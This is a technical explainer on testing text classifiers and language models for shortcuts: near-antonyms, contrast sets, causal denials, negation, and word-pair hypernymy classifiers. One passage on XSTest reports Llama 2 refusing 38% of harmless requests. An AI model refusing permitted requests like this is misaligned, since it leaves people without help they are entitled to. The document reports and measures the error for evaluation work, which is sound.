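Glockner and colleagues attribute the high scores on synonyms to word overlap, since models tend to answer "entailment" when two sentences are nearly identical. The scores therefore do not show that the models recognised synonyms. The same tendency would also cause errors on antonyms, whether or not their embeddings were close.

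But all the new pairs overlap to about the same degree, and the accuracy of Decomposable Attention still depended on which words had changed. Glockner and colleagues grouped the contradictions by the cosine similarity of the two words:

| Cosine similarity of the two words | Contradictions labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 46.2% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 42.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 37.5% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 29.7% |
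| 0.9–1.0 | 20.2% |

Overlap cannot explain this fall, so closeness in embedding space probably contributed to the errors. It may not account for the whole trend, because the groups contain different kinds of words. Ordinals and names of countries have very similar vectors, but the training sentences may also contrast them less often than they contrast colours. A control group of unrelated words would have helped separate these influences, but there was none.

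ESIM was much more accurate on word pairs that had appeared more often in training contradictions. It was right on 40.2% of the pairs that had never appeared in one, 70.6% of those that had appeared one to four times, and 98.5% of those that had appeared at least 100 times. The model could learn that two particular words exclude each other, but it needed examples of that pair. Adding MNLI to the SNLI training data almost doubled the amount of data and raised ESIM's score on the new test from 65.6% to 74.9%.

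KIM did better because it could look up the relation in WordNet. This information added less than one percentage point on the ordinary test but 18 points on the new one. A simple program that used only WordNet relations scored 85.8% on the new test.

### How later models have done

Transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and today's language models, nearly closed the gap within a year. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on the pairs from 2018. The small version scored 92.2% and the large one 94.2%, about as high as the estimate for people. Chien and Kalita credit BERT's training on a large amount of general text. *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (2019) also reports high accuracy for BERT on this test.

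The overall scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87%. But they can still be used to calculate minimum accuracies. The large BERT made about 475 errors. If all of them had been on the 1,853 antonym pairs, it would still have got 74% of those right, compared with 47% for Decomposable Attention and 72% for ESIM. If all had been on the 1,029 pairs that were not contradictions, it would still have got more than half of those right. So BERT was not simply answering "contradiction" whenever a word changed, though its separate accuracies on antonyms and synonyms can't be determined from the totals.

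Relation classifiers depend mainly on verbs, which make up only part of that test. *Language Models for Lexical Inference in Context* (Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) uses pairs of sentences that share their arguments but differ in the verb. For example, "Bezos runs Amazon" implies "Bezos leads Amazon". Earlier methods relied on verb similarity, which does not separate implication from opposition. On a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, the best earlier method reached 18.7 and the best version of RoBERTa reached 83.9. That version's "yes" labels were right 85% of the time, and it found 70% of the true implications. It evaluated both statements that the implication holds and statements that it does not. Adding the second kind of statement raised a smaller RoBERTa's score from 71.2 to 76.9.

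In *BioNLI*, Bastan and colleagues took conclusions about how one substance affects another and replaced words such as "promotion" with near-antonyms such as "inhibition". The classifier had to decide whether the experiments in the abstract supported the new conclusion. Two biomedical versions of BERT reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, in the mid-70s across all types of false conclusion. But the training set included 711 examples with such replacements, so the result does not show how the classifiers would have done without them.

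More recent tests find milder failures. Zgreabăn and colleagues replaced a word that appears in both sentences of a pair, which left the correct label unchanged. They tested fine-tuned models and two small language models from 2024, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on individual variants was close to accuracy on the original pairs. But when a pair counted as correct only if the model got more than about half of its variants right, most scores fell below the original accuracy. This test measures stability under changes that don't affect the label, so it corresponds to the synonym part of a near-antonym test and doesn't establish whether the models separate opposites.

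*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examined whether causal words alone drive the judgements of Qwen-14B, a mid-sized language model. It read the judgements from the model's internal activations, which were more reliable than its written yes-or-no answers. In sets of 20 items, removing the causal verbs from descriptions of a real causal link did not change the judgement, and adding "a causes b" against the stated evidence did not produce a false "yes". This suggests that the model represents more than words close to "causes", at least when it has evidence to reason from. However, 20 correct judgements out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%.

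These results don't guarantee that a new classifier will pass, so each one needs its own test. Even a strong model may not learn to tell opposites apart if it can fit its training sentences without doing so.

### Contrast sets

The near-antonym test is a special case of a broader method. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that dataset creators make small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct label. The original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. In one of their examples, a sentence says that an astronaut's career followed a normal course "once" NASA had picked her, and changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events. The edited text keeps nearly all the words that a classifier could use as a shortcut, but it needs a different label. UNMASK instead removes the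 cue and keeps the label.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and found that accuracy fell by up to 25%. One person could often make 1,000 examples in about a week. The researchers advise against choosing edits based on where a particular model fails, because the test would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

Contrast sets use natural sentences and many kinds of edits, so they can expose problems that a near-antonym test would miss. But they reveal less about the cause of an error, because they lack the near-antonym test's matched synonyms and unrelated verbs.

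Gardner and colleagues also propose a stricter score, contrast consistency, which counts a set as correct only if the classifier labels every example in it correctly. In the invented test above, a set could be one frame filled in turn with a synonym, a near-antonym and an unrelated verb. If errors were independent, the neighbourhood classifier would get about 17% of the sets right (0.94 × 0.19 × 0.94), and the classifier that had learned the relation would get about 85% right (0.94 × 0.95 × 0.95).

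Consistency falls quickly as the sets grow. If errors are independent, a classifier that gets 97% of individual examples right would get only 54% of sets of 20 entirely right. A tester should therefore report the set size and the ordinary acceptance rates along with consistency.

According to Gardner and colleagues, contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can show that a model has misplaced the boundary between labels, but they can't confirm that the whole boundary is correct. The same is true of near-antonym tests. For instance, a classifier can pass one and still mislabel denials, which need a separate test.

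### Results that look better or worse than they are

**Tone.** People mostly use "cause" for unwelcome outcomes, such as accidents and illnesses, whereas "prevent" and "avert" often describe something welcome. A classifier could use this difference and output "yes" whenever a verb sounds unfavourable. It would accept "triggers" and reject "prevents", and so pass the test without having learned the relation. To check for this, the tester can choose verbs for which tone and relation do not go together:

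| | Unfavourable tone | Favourable tone |
|---|---|---|
| Brings something about | "triggers", "provokes" | "fosters", "nurtures" |
| Stops something | "thwarts", "stifles" | "averts", "protects against" |

A classifier that reacts to tone accepts the verbs in the left-hand column, and one that has learned the relation accepts those in the top row. The frames should include both welcome and unwelcome outcomes, because the nouns have a tone too.

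If the annotation guide counts prevention as causal, as Hagen and colleagues' guide explicitly does, a classifier that accepts 81% of the near-antonyms may be labeling them as the guide intends. Other definitions are ambiguous. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives a language model a definition of causality that covers one event causing or influencing another, and a reader could reasonably decide that preventing something influences it. The people who check the test labels should therefore use the same guide that was used for the training labels, and the tester should look up how the training set labels sentences about prevention.

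If prevention counts as causal, the test needs other verbs that are close to "causes" but have the label "no". Good candidates are "precedes", "accompanies" and "correlates with", since they appear in similar scientific sentences without stating that one thing causes another. They serve the same purpose even though they are not opposites of "causes".

A classifier may reject "prevents" because the training set contained that verb with the label "no". What it learned about that word is useful but may not carry over to "averts". ESIM's results for frequent and rare word pairs are one example. Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) found another in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* by swapping the antonyms in contradictory sentence pairs. If one sentence puts a football match at sunset and the other puts it at sunrise, the two still contradict each other after the swap.

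The three models were 73–95% accurate on all the exchanged pairs, but only 40–60% accurate on the few whose antonyms had never occurred in that order during training. A model that had learned that antonymy works in both directions would not have depended on the order. The sample was small, but the result fits the findings for ESIM.

A near-antonym test of a single-sentence classifier should use near-antonyms that never occurred in the labelled data. If a developer added "prevents" to the training set after an earlier failure, passing a new test with "prevents" is weak evidence that the problem is solved. Verbs such as "averts", "forestalls" and "precludes" would make a better test.

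### How many verbs a test needs

Putting 5 near-antonyms into 200 sentence frames produces 1,000 test sentences, but the results are not independent. If the classifier accepts "inhibits" in one frame, it will probably accept it in most others.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction for test items built from templates. Suppose each verb appears in m frames and ρ is the correlation between results for the same verb. It is 0 if the result in one frame gives no information about the others, and 1 if each verb always receives the same label. The design effect is then

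DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and n sentences are worth n / DEFF independent observations. With m = 200 and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.8 = 160.2, so the 1,000 sentences are worth only about 6 observations.

Using more verbs in fewer frames gives a much more precise result without requiring more sentences. The table assumes an acceptance rate of 81% and ρ = 0.8.

| Design (1,000 sentences each) | Independent observations | Approximate 95% margin of error |
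|---|---|---|
| 5 verbs in 200 frames | 6 | ±31 points |
| 50 verbs in 20 frames | 62 | ±10 points |
| 200 verbs in 5 frames | 238 | ±5 points |

A tester who treated the sentences as independent would report a margin of ±2.4 points in all three cases.

This problem also affects well-known tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly results within a group are correlated. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times as large as the uncorrected one. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers a simulation that draws whole groups at random instead of single items. In a near-antonym test, each group would contain all the sentences with one verb.

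Since synonyms and near-antonyms appear in the same frames, the tester can also calculate the difference between their acceptance rates within each frame. This removes the variation that comes from some frames being harder than others, but it does not make up for a small number of verbs. Miller recommends a similar paired comparison for two models that answer the same questions.

A tester also needs many verbs to establish that the acceptance rate is low. Suppose the classifier rejects all ten near-antonyms in a test, each in every frame. If the ten are a random sample of such verbs, up to 26% of all near-antonyms could still trigger a "yes" at the 95% confidence level. Lowering this limit to 5% would take 59 verbs, all rejected. English may not have that many close opposites of "causes", so a tester may have to add phrases such as "guards against" or include the opposites of other cue words.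 With only five verbs, neither the formula nor the simulation is reliable, and each verb's acceptance rate is more informative than a margin of error.

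## Does the classifier notice when the relation is denied or only mentioned?

Denials such as "Stress does not cause insomnia" keep the cue word, which a near-antonym test would replace, but don't assert the relation. Lexical memorisation and neighbourhood learning both lead to a wrong "yes" on these sentences, so the tester doesn't have to measure distances between words or find verbs that are missing from the training set. But the tester can't tell from a wrong "yes" which of the two shortcuts the classifier uses.

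The test needs two comparison groups. Sentences that assert the relation show how often the classifier correctly detects it, and sentences on similar topics with no causal content show how often it produces a false positive.

### Ways to deny a causal claim

Hagen and colleagues listed ways a sentence can deny causation before they built their corpus. They started from three conditions that Cécile Grivaz proposed in 2010 for causal claims: the cause comes before the effect, the effect is less likely without the cause, and it is clear which of the two is the cause. A sentence can deny causation by saying "not" or by contradicting one of these conditions. The table applies most of the list to the stress example.

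| Kind of denial | Example | Contains the cue "cause"? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negation | "Stress does not cause insomnia" | yes |
| Another cause | "Something other than stress causes insomnia" | yes |
| Negated context | "It is wrong that stress causes insomnia" | yes |
| No difference | "Insomnia is equally likely without stress" | no |
| Lack of effect | "She was under stress and did not get insomnia" | no |
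| Unexpected outcome | "He got insomnia despite a restful holiday" | no |
| Coincidence | "Her stress and her insomnia began independently" | no |
| Order in time | "The stress began only after the insomnia" | no |

Only the first three rows keep the cue, so only they test whether the classifier uses more than the cue. The other five test whether it recognises denials in general. A classifier that had memorised "causes" would reject those five without detecting any denial, because they lack the word, so a tester should report the two groups separately.

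The negation can also be in a separate sentence from the claim. A news story may quote a causal claim in one sentence and call it false in the next, and a classifier that reads one sentence at a time cannot tell that the claim was denied.

In their guide, Hagen and colleagues count a sentence as denying a causal link only if a reader could otherwise have expected the link. "He told a joke and no one laughed" qualifies because jokes usually make people laugh. A sentence about someone who came home to an empty mailbox does not, because nobody would expect coming home to affect the mail.

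### Rewriting a news corpus

The corpus began as the second version of *The Causal News Corpus*. Hagen and colleagues rewrote about half of its causal sentences by hand so that they denied the causal link. They had tried language models first, but these often changed too much or negated the wrong part. For example, one original sentence reported that a party condemned members of a rival party who had interrupted its campaign. GPT-4o (2024) wrote that the members "did not interrupt" the campaign, which left a causal claim with a strange cause. The human version denied the causal link by saying that the party did not condemn the members despite the interruption.

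Two annotators then relabelled the whole corpus. To measure their agreement, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of sentences on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.69 on a first batch of 100 sentences. After the annotators discussed their differences and extended the guide, it was 0.74 on 300 sentences. If the three labels were equally common, p_e would be one third, and a kappa of 0.74 would mean they agreed on about 83% of the sentences. The remaining disagreement suggests that people also find some of these cases hard.

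The finished corpus has 892 sentences that assert a causal link, 910 that deny one and 1,613 that do neither. Relabelling exposed mistakes in the older corpus, including a few denials labelled as causal. One was about protesters who had descended on a town in defiance of a police ban. Annotators for another collection, PolitiCause, were told to label sentences such as "The policy did not improve the situation" as causal. A classifier trained on labels like these would have to accept some denials as causal to match its own data.

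Hagen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa once on the older corpus, which has no label for denials, and once on the new one. The table shows how often each version labelled the 340 validation sentences as causal.

| Validation sentences | Trained without labelled denials | Trained with labelled denials |
|---|---|---|
| 80 that assert a causal link | 63 (79%) | 56 (70%) |
| 105 that deny one | 50 (48%) | 3 (3%) |
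| 155 that do neither | 28 (18%) | 24 (15%) |

Without labelled denials, the classifier accepted far more denials than sentences with no causal content. Its acceptance rate for denials was about 49% of the way from the bottom row to the top row. It may have rejected some of the other denials only because the rewriting had removed their causal connective, for instance by changing "because of" to "despite". The published counts do not separate the denials that kept their cue from those that lost it, so they do not show how many denials the classifier noticed.

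The same classifier did worse on denials of training sentences. It labelled 492 of 803 of them as causal, or 61%, compared with 48% of the validation denials. Hagen and colleagues suggest overfitting. If "A causes B" was in the training set, they suggest, the classifier is more likely to label "A does not cause B" as causal. The 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain. It also fits with the classifier having memorised particular events along with general cues. Denials of held-out sentences are therefore the better test of how a classifier will handle new text. Denials of training sentences help measure how much it has memorised.

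### What changed when the training set had denials

The version trained on the new corpus classified 99 of the 105 validation denials correctly. It labelled three of the others as causal and three as neither. Webis, which built the corpus, reports on its *Causality Detection* page that models trained without denials mistake them for causal claims more than ten times as often.

The classifier got 99 of the 105 denials right without labelling nearly everything as a denial. Hagen and colleagues also ran it on the older validation set, where 185 sentences assert a causal link. Eighty of these appear unchanged in the new set, and the totals imply that the other 105 are the originals of the 105 denials. Subtracting the results for the 80 unchanged sentences leaves 88 of the 105 originals labelled as causal. So the classifier labelled both the original and the rewritten sentence correctly in at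 least 88 + 99 − 105 = 82 of the pairs, or 78%. That is good contrast consistency for a small model.

The classifier may still be recognizing denials by their odd wording. It got 94% of them right, but only 70% of the causal sentences and 81% of the rest. Journalists wrote the other sentences, whereas the denials were rewritten for the corpus, and rewriting can leave traces. Hagen and colleagues give the example of workers who went on strike "despite demanding a minimum pay", which a journalist would be unlikely to write. They argue that odd sentences make the test better because a classifier cannot rely on what it has learned about strikes. That is true if the classifier has never trained on such sentences, but training on them can teach it to treat the oddness as a cue.

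Two more sets of sentences would help to settle this: causal sentences that the same people had rewritten without changing the label, and denials that journalists wrote themselves. If the classifier took many of the rewritten causal sentences for denials, it would be reacting to the rewriting. Whether such training teaches the relation or only adds another cue depends on the rest of the training data.

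### The Touché competition

The corpus, now called the Countercausal News Corpus, was the basis of Touché's *Causality Extraction*, a public competition in 2026. The competition had three parts: detecting sentences with causal information, finding the phrases that could be causes or effects, and determining polarity, which is whether the sentence supports a causal link between two marked phrases, refutes it or does neither.

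Only the polarity part tests whether a classifier distinguishes denials from assertions. In the detection part, a denial counts as causal information, so "Stress does not cause insomnia" has the same correct label as "Stress causes insomnia", and a program that reacts to "cause" gets both right. *Shrome at Touché* (Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar, 2026) reports that a logistic regression over weighted word counts reached an F1 score of 0.793 on the development set for detection, against 0.869 for a fine-tuned BERT. This is a respectable score for a method with no access to word order. A developer who saw only the detection results could easily overestimate what the classifier had learned.

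Two teams took part, and neither beat the organisers' own system on polarity. The scores are macro-averaged F1, which gives each of the three labels equal weight.

| System | Polarity on the held-out test |
|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.839 |
| Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar | 0.817 |
| Other team | 0.778 |

Although these scores are well short of perfect, they do not show that the systems often mistook denials for assertions. Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar combined four BERT classifiers and published the detailed errors of one of them on the development set. That classifier labelled five of 118 denials as causal and six of 120 causal pairs as denials. Its largest group of errors was 21 pairs with no stated link that it labelled as either causal or denials. The combined system scored 0.903 on the development set, almost nine points higher than on new sentences. The researchers say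 the likely reason is that they made many of their choices using the development set.

The label for "A prevents B" is also unsettled in the competition. In the 2025 guide, Hagen and colleagues count it as causal, but their catalogue also lists it among the ways to express that A does not cause B, because preventing B implies not causing it. Annotators were to record only the claim that the sentence makes directly. Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar report that in a later version of the paper, such sentences count as neither causal nor a denial. For their own training set, they had a language model write extra denials and deliberately included some of the form "A prevents B", while acknowledging that this could introduce wrong labels.

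So "Stress prevents insomnia" could have any of the three labels, depending on whose data the classifier learned from. Such sentences belong in the near-antonym test, because mixing them with ordinary denials would produce an error rate that partly reflects differences in how datasets label them.

### How language models handle "not"

The first well-known tests of negation in language models, from 2020, had the models fill gaps in sentences. Allyson Ettinger found that BERT rated "bird" a likely completion for both "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...". Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze got similar results with pairs such as "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ...". However, filling a gap is not classification. A model learns to complete sentences from what people write, and people seldom have a reason to write what a robin is not.

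*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites two later studies, from 2022 and 2023, in which some BERT-type models did respond to negation when they had enough context. For larger models, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues, which found that size alone did not help and sometimes hurt, and that only training to follow instructions eased the problem.

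Zhou and colleagues tested six recent open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 pairs of prompts. One pair asks for an animal that is an amphibian and for one that is not. For each prompt, the models had to prefer the right one of two words. They did so for 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones.

The models did respond to "not", although these last figures look like guessing. If the word had made no difference, they would have kept the preference they showed on the positive prompts and been right on only about 4–8% of the negated ones. In at least 95% of the pairs, adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction, but often not far enough to change which word came first. A text classifier can fail in the same way, by giving a denial a lower probability than the matching assertion but leaving both above the threshold for "yes". Comparing the two probabilities,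 as in the near-antonym test, will reveal this.

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) contains the recent test closest to classification. A model receives one or three statements about events, followed by a claim, and must classify the claim as necessarily true, necessarily false or undetermined. Given the statement "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false, but "John visited PlaceB" is undetermined because the statement is only about PlaceA.

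The correct answer follows from a short formula. Let p_i be +1 if statement i affirms an event and −1 if it denies one, and let p_c be the same for the claim. Let m_i be 1 if statement i and the claim describe the same event, and 0 otherwise. Then

r = Σ m_i p_i p_c

and the claim is true if r = 1, false if r = −1 and undetermined if r = 0, provided that at most one statement matches the claim. Two denials of the same event multiply to +1, so "John did not visit PlaceA" makes the identical claim true. A "not" in a statement about some other event is multiplied by zero.

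Of seven open models, only Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B were more than 85% accurate in all the tests. The other four were below 60% when the events did not match. Doan and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini more closely with prompts that contained one relevant statement and two irrelevant ones, on which the models were 99% and 89% accurate. Adding or removing "not" in an irrelevant statement left the answer unchanged in 99% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 92% for Phi-4 Mini. These results suggest that a small model can handle negation when classifying simple sentences with proper names, though many models of similar size still do not.

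Stronger models have trouble with negation in a harder task. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and counted how often a model repeated the answer it had correctly given to the question without "not". Across eight models, the rate was between 37% and 71%. It was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, both commercial models. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it originally.

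Those rates should not be applied to classifiers, because a model answering such a question has to produce a different city, whereas a classifier only has to output "no". The questions are also so strange that a model might treat "not" as a mistake. The link with confidence is still worth checking in classifiers. If a classifier is very sure that "Smoking causes cancer" states a causal link, the denial may still score above the threshold. A denial test should therefore include claims that the classifier accepts with high confidence as well as borderline ones.

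Results can also depend on the format of the test. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that language models distinguish negated from non-negated text quite well when they compare two texts directly, but warns that this may not hold in other tests. It may not hold for a classifier that labels single sentences, because the classifier isn't given the assertion and the denial together.

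### Texts that mention something without endorsing it

A writer can use a cue without asserting what usually goes with it, for example by denying a claim, quoting it, asking about it or condemning it. In content moderation, a classifier that mistakes these uses for assertions can silence people who object to abuse.

HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, is a set of tests for hate speech classifiers. It has 29 groups of short texts, 18 of them hateful and 11 not. Some of the non-hateful texts quote a hateful statement to condemn it, and others negate one. The BERT classifiers in the original study labelled most of the condemnations as hateful. A classifier that accepts "It is wrong that stress causes insomnia" makes the same error, because the cue is present but the author rejects what it expresses.

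The suite includes hateful texts that negate something positive, for example by saying that a group does not deserve a right. A classifier that treated every negation as harmless would get these wrong.

XSTest, also by Röttger and colleagues, appeared in 2023 and applies the idea to chatbots. It has 250 harmless requests that contain dangerous-sounding words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Llama 2, a model from the same year, refused 38% of them outright. Deciding whether to refuse a request takes a similar judgement to labelling it harmful or harmless. The set also has 200 harmful requests, without which a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score.

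Both results come from models that developers have long since replaced, so they illustrate the error but are weak evidence of how common it is now. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports a related error from a recent audit by Elkins and Chun (2026), in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time with a simple negation and 100% of the time with a compound one. These models missed that the text forbade the action, much as the classifier in HateCheck misses that the author condemns the statement. In both cases, the words for the action or insult affect the output more than the words that forbid or condemn it.

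### When "not" becomes a cue

A classifier can learn to reject denials without working out what they deny. If most training sentences with "not" are labelled "no", the word alone predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues cite two 2018 studies that found such patterns around negation words in datasets of sentence pairs. Probes meant to separate true statements from false ones may have the same problem.

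*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) separately tests two abilities that a model needs: recognising the negation word and working out its scope, which is the part of the sentence that the negation applies to. A classifier that uses "not" as a cue can recognise the word but can't work out its scope.

A classifier could use negation words as a shortcut on the Countercausal News Corpus. Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar counted words such as "not", "never" and "falsely" in the development set for polarity and found them in 67.8% of the denials, 15.8% of the causal pairs and 29.5% of the pairs with no stated link. If the task were only to tell denials from assertions, the rule "a negation word means a denial" would be right about 76% of the time.

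The published error counts show that their classifier did more than follow that rule. Of the 118 denials, 38 contained none of the listed words. The classifier mislabelled only 13 denials altogether, so it must have recognised at least 25 of those 38. A negation word also came with 19 causal pairs and 78 pairs with no stated link. The classifier labelled only 15 of all the causal and no-link pairs as denials, so it avoided that mistake on at least 82 of these 97. It may still have relied on words outside the list, such as "despite", which the rewritten sentences often use.

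A test can separate the two abilities by varying the negation word and the assertion independently:

| | With a negation word | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Asserts the link** | "Nobody doubts that stress causes insomnia" | "Stress causes insomnia" |
| **Denies the link** | "Stress does not cause insomnia" | "It is a myth that stress causes insomnia" |

A classifier that accepts the cue unless it finds a negation word classifies the top right and bottom left cells correctly and the other two incorrectly. With equal numbers of sentences in each cell, it would be 50% accurate. Many simple denial tests use only the two cells it classifies correctly, so it would be 100% accurate on them.

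A classifier can also learn "myth" as a cue, so passing this test is stronger evidence if the forms of denial were absent from the labelled training data. A developer who trained on "does not cause" could test with "The idea that stress causes insomnia has no basis" or another form from the catalogue. Prefixes are worth testing too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* compares negation by a separate word, such as "not", with negation by a prefix, such as "un-", using a distinction drawn in 2025. For causal claims, the tester could contrast "Stress is not related to insomnia" with "Stress is unrelated to insomnia".

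The hardest version uses the same sentence for both labels. In "Stress causes insomnia but does not cause hair loss", the correct label is "yes" if the marked phrases are "stress" and "insomnia" and "no" if they are "stress" and "hair loss". A classifier that only checks whether the sentence contains "not" must get one of them wrong. A classifier that labels whichever effect is closer to "not" as "no" could still pass, but it would fail on "Hair loss, unlike insomnia, is not caused by stress", where "not" is closer to "insomnia" but denies only the link with hair loss. The Touché polarity data have a suitable format because they label marked pairs of phrases instead of whole sentences. Their training set contains 4,603 such pairs from 3,075 sentences, so a tester could look there for sentences that assert one link and deny another.

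## How can a classifier of word pairs succeed without comparing the two words?

Some relation classifiers receive two words and no sentence. Given the embeddings of "dog" and "animal", the classifier must decide whether a dog is a kind of animal, a relation called hypernymy. In a pair (x, y), x is the supposed instance and y the supposed category, so (dog, animal) is correct and (rifle, animal) is wrong. Researchers wanted to use these classifiers to extend databases such as WordNet. *Relations such as Hypernymy* (Roller and Erk, 2016) points out that such databases are expensive to build and always incomplete.

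The classifier's input is usually either the concatenation of the two word vectors or their difference, y − x. The classifier is often linear, as in logistic regression, so its score is a weighted sum of the input values. Most experiments on these classifiers date from 2015 to 2018, but their main finding still holds with better embeddings because it follows from the form of the classifier.

### High scores from one word

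Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, tested whether such classifiers use both words. Of the five datasets they collected, BLESS and the Baroni dataset cover only hypernymy, while the other three cover broader kinds of inference, such as from "flu" to "fever". They built nine sets of word vectors from Wikipedia and trained logistic regressions and support vector machines (SVMs, another common type of classifier) separately on the concatenation of the two words' vectors, their difference, the vector for x alone and the vector for y alone.

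One experiment split each dataset at random and gave the classifier only the identity of y, the second word in each pair. Without embeddings, the classifier could only memorise which second words went with "yes". The experiment then added word vectors to the input and compared the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Pairs | Share of correct pairs | Identity of y only | With word vectors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
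| Kotlerman | 2,940 | 30% | 0.346 | 0.437 |
| BLESS | 14,547 | 9% | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Baroni | 2,770 | 50% | 0.638 | 0.802 |
| Turney | 1,692 | 54% | 0.644 | 0.747 |
| Levy | 12,602 | 7% | 0.302 | 0.370 |

On BLESS, the vectors added nothing to what lexical memorisation had already achieved. On the other large dataset, Levy, they added about seven points.

To rule out memorisation, Levy and colleagues switched to a lexical split. They assigned each word at random to either the training or the test vocabulary and discarded every pair with one word from each. The next table compares the best trained classifier with the best one given only y, and with a rule that accepts a pair if the cosine similarity of its words exceeds a threshold. The last column gives the F1 score of a program that accepts every pair. This score equals 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of correct pairs, taken here from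 the full dataset.

| Dataset | Best trained classifier | Only y | Cosine similarity | Accept every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| BLESS | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 | 0.168 |
| Baroni | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.667 |
| Turney | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 | 0.704 |
| Levy | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

On four of the five datasets, the best classifier was less than five points ahead of one that never saw x. Levy and colleagues conclude that the classifiers ignore most of the information in x. But on the Kotlerman and Turney datasets, no method clearly beat the program that accepts every pair, so the small gaps there may only mean that no method worked. The evidence is much stronger on the BLESS and Levy datasets, where a classifier that saw only y scored far above that program and adding x improved the score by three points or less.

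The exception, Baroni, fits the same explanation. Its wrong pairs recombine the words of correct ones, so the same categories appear in both groups and y alone is little help in telling them apart. A classifier given only y scored about as well as one that accepts every pair, and the simple cosine rule beat all the trained classifiers.

### Match error

If the classifiers only check whether y looks like a category, they should also accept pairs in which x and y do not belong together. To test this, Levy and colleagues paired every x with every y from the correct test pairs and kept the combinations that were not already among them, such as (banana, animal). They measured the share of these mismatched pairs that a classifier accepts, which they called its match error, and compared it with recall.

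Across all their classifiers and datasets, the two were nearly equal. The fitted line was

match error = 0.935 × recall

so a classifier that found 80% of the correct pairs would accept about 75% of the mismatched ones. A few of the "mismatched" pairs were probably correct. If a test set contains (dog, animal) and (cat, mammal), for instance, the method counts (dog, mammal) as wrong. This inflates the match error somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a ratio so close to 1.

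The test words had not occurred in training, so the classifiers could not have memorised them. They had learned something more general about categories and applied it regardless of x.

### Why a linear score cannot compare the words

A linear classifier that receives the concatenation of x and y has one set of weights, a, for the numbers in x and another, b, for the numbers in y. Its score is

s(x, y) = a · x + b · y + c

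and it accepts the pair if s is above zero. (Any other threshold can go into the constant c.) The difference gives the same form, since w · (y − x) + c is the score above with a = −w and b = w. Each word makes its own contribution, whatever the other word is. Roller and Erk derive this split and describe a and b as measuring how typical each word is for its position.

Now take two correct pairs, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and exchange their categories. Then

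s(x₁, y₁) + s(x₂, y₂) = s(x₁, y₂) + s(x₂, y₁)

because both sides equal a · x₁ + a · x₂ + b · y₁ + b · y₂ + 2c. If the classifier accepts (dog, animal) and (rifle, weapon), the left side is positive, so the right side is positive too. At least one of (dog, weapon) and (rifle, animal) must therefore score above zero, and the classifier accepts it.

Suppose "dog" contributes 1 and "rifle" 0.5, "animal" contributes 2 and "weapon" 1.5, and c is −1.5.

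| | "animal" | "weapon" |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| "rifle" | 1.0 | 0.5 |

All four scores are positive. Different weights could push one of the exchanged pairs below zero, but not both while the correct pairs stay above zero, so the classifier can get at most three of the four pairs right. More training data and longer vectors cannot change this. Embeddings from a current language model cannot change it either, as long as the model embeds each word separately and a linear classifier classifies the pair.

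The argument extends to larger sets. Take n correct pairs with n different categories, and suppose that all n(n − 1) mismatched combinations are wrong. Each x and each y occurs equally often in the mismatched pairs, so a linear classifier gives them the same average score as the correct pairs. If it accepts every correct pair (100% recall), it must also accept at least one of the two exchanges for any two of them. It therefore accepts at least half of the mismatched pairs, which is a match error of at least 50%.

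The observed ratio of 0.935 is well above this minimum. Additivity guarantees that a linear classifier will accept many mismatched pairs, but it does not explain why the tested classifiers accepted nearly as many mismatched pairs as correct ones. That also depends on the weights they learned, which evidently favoured categories in general.

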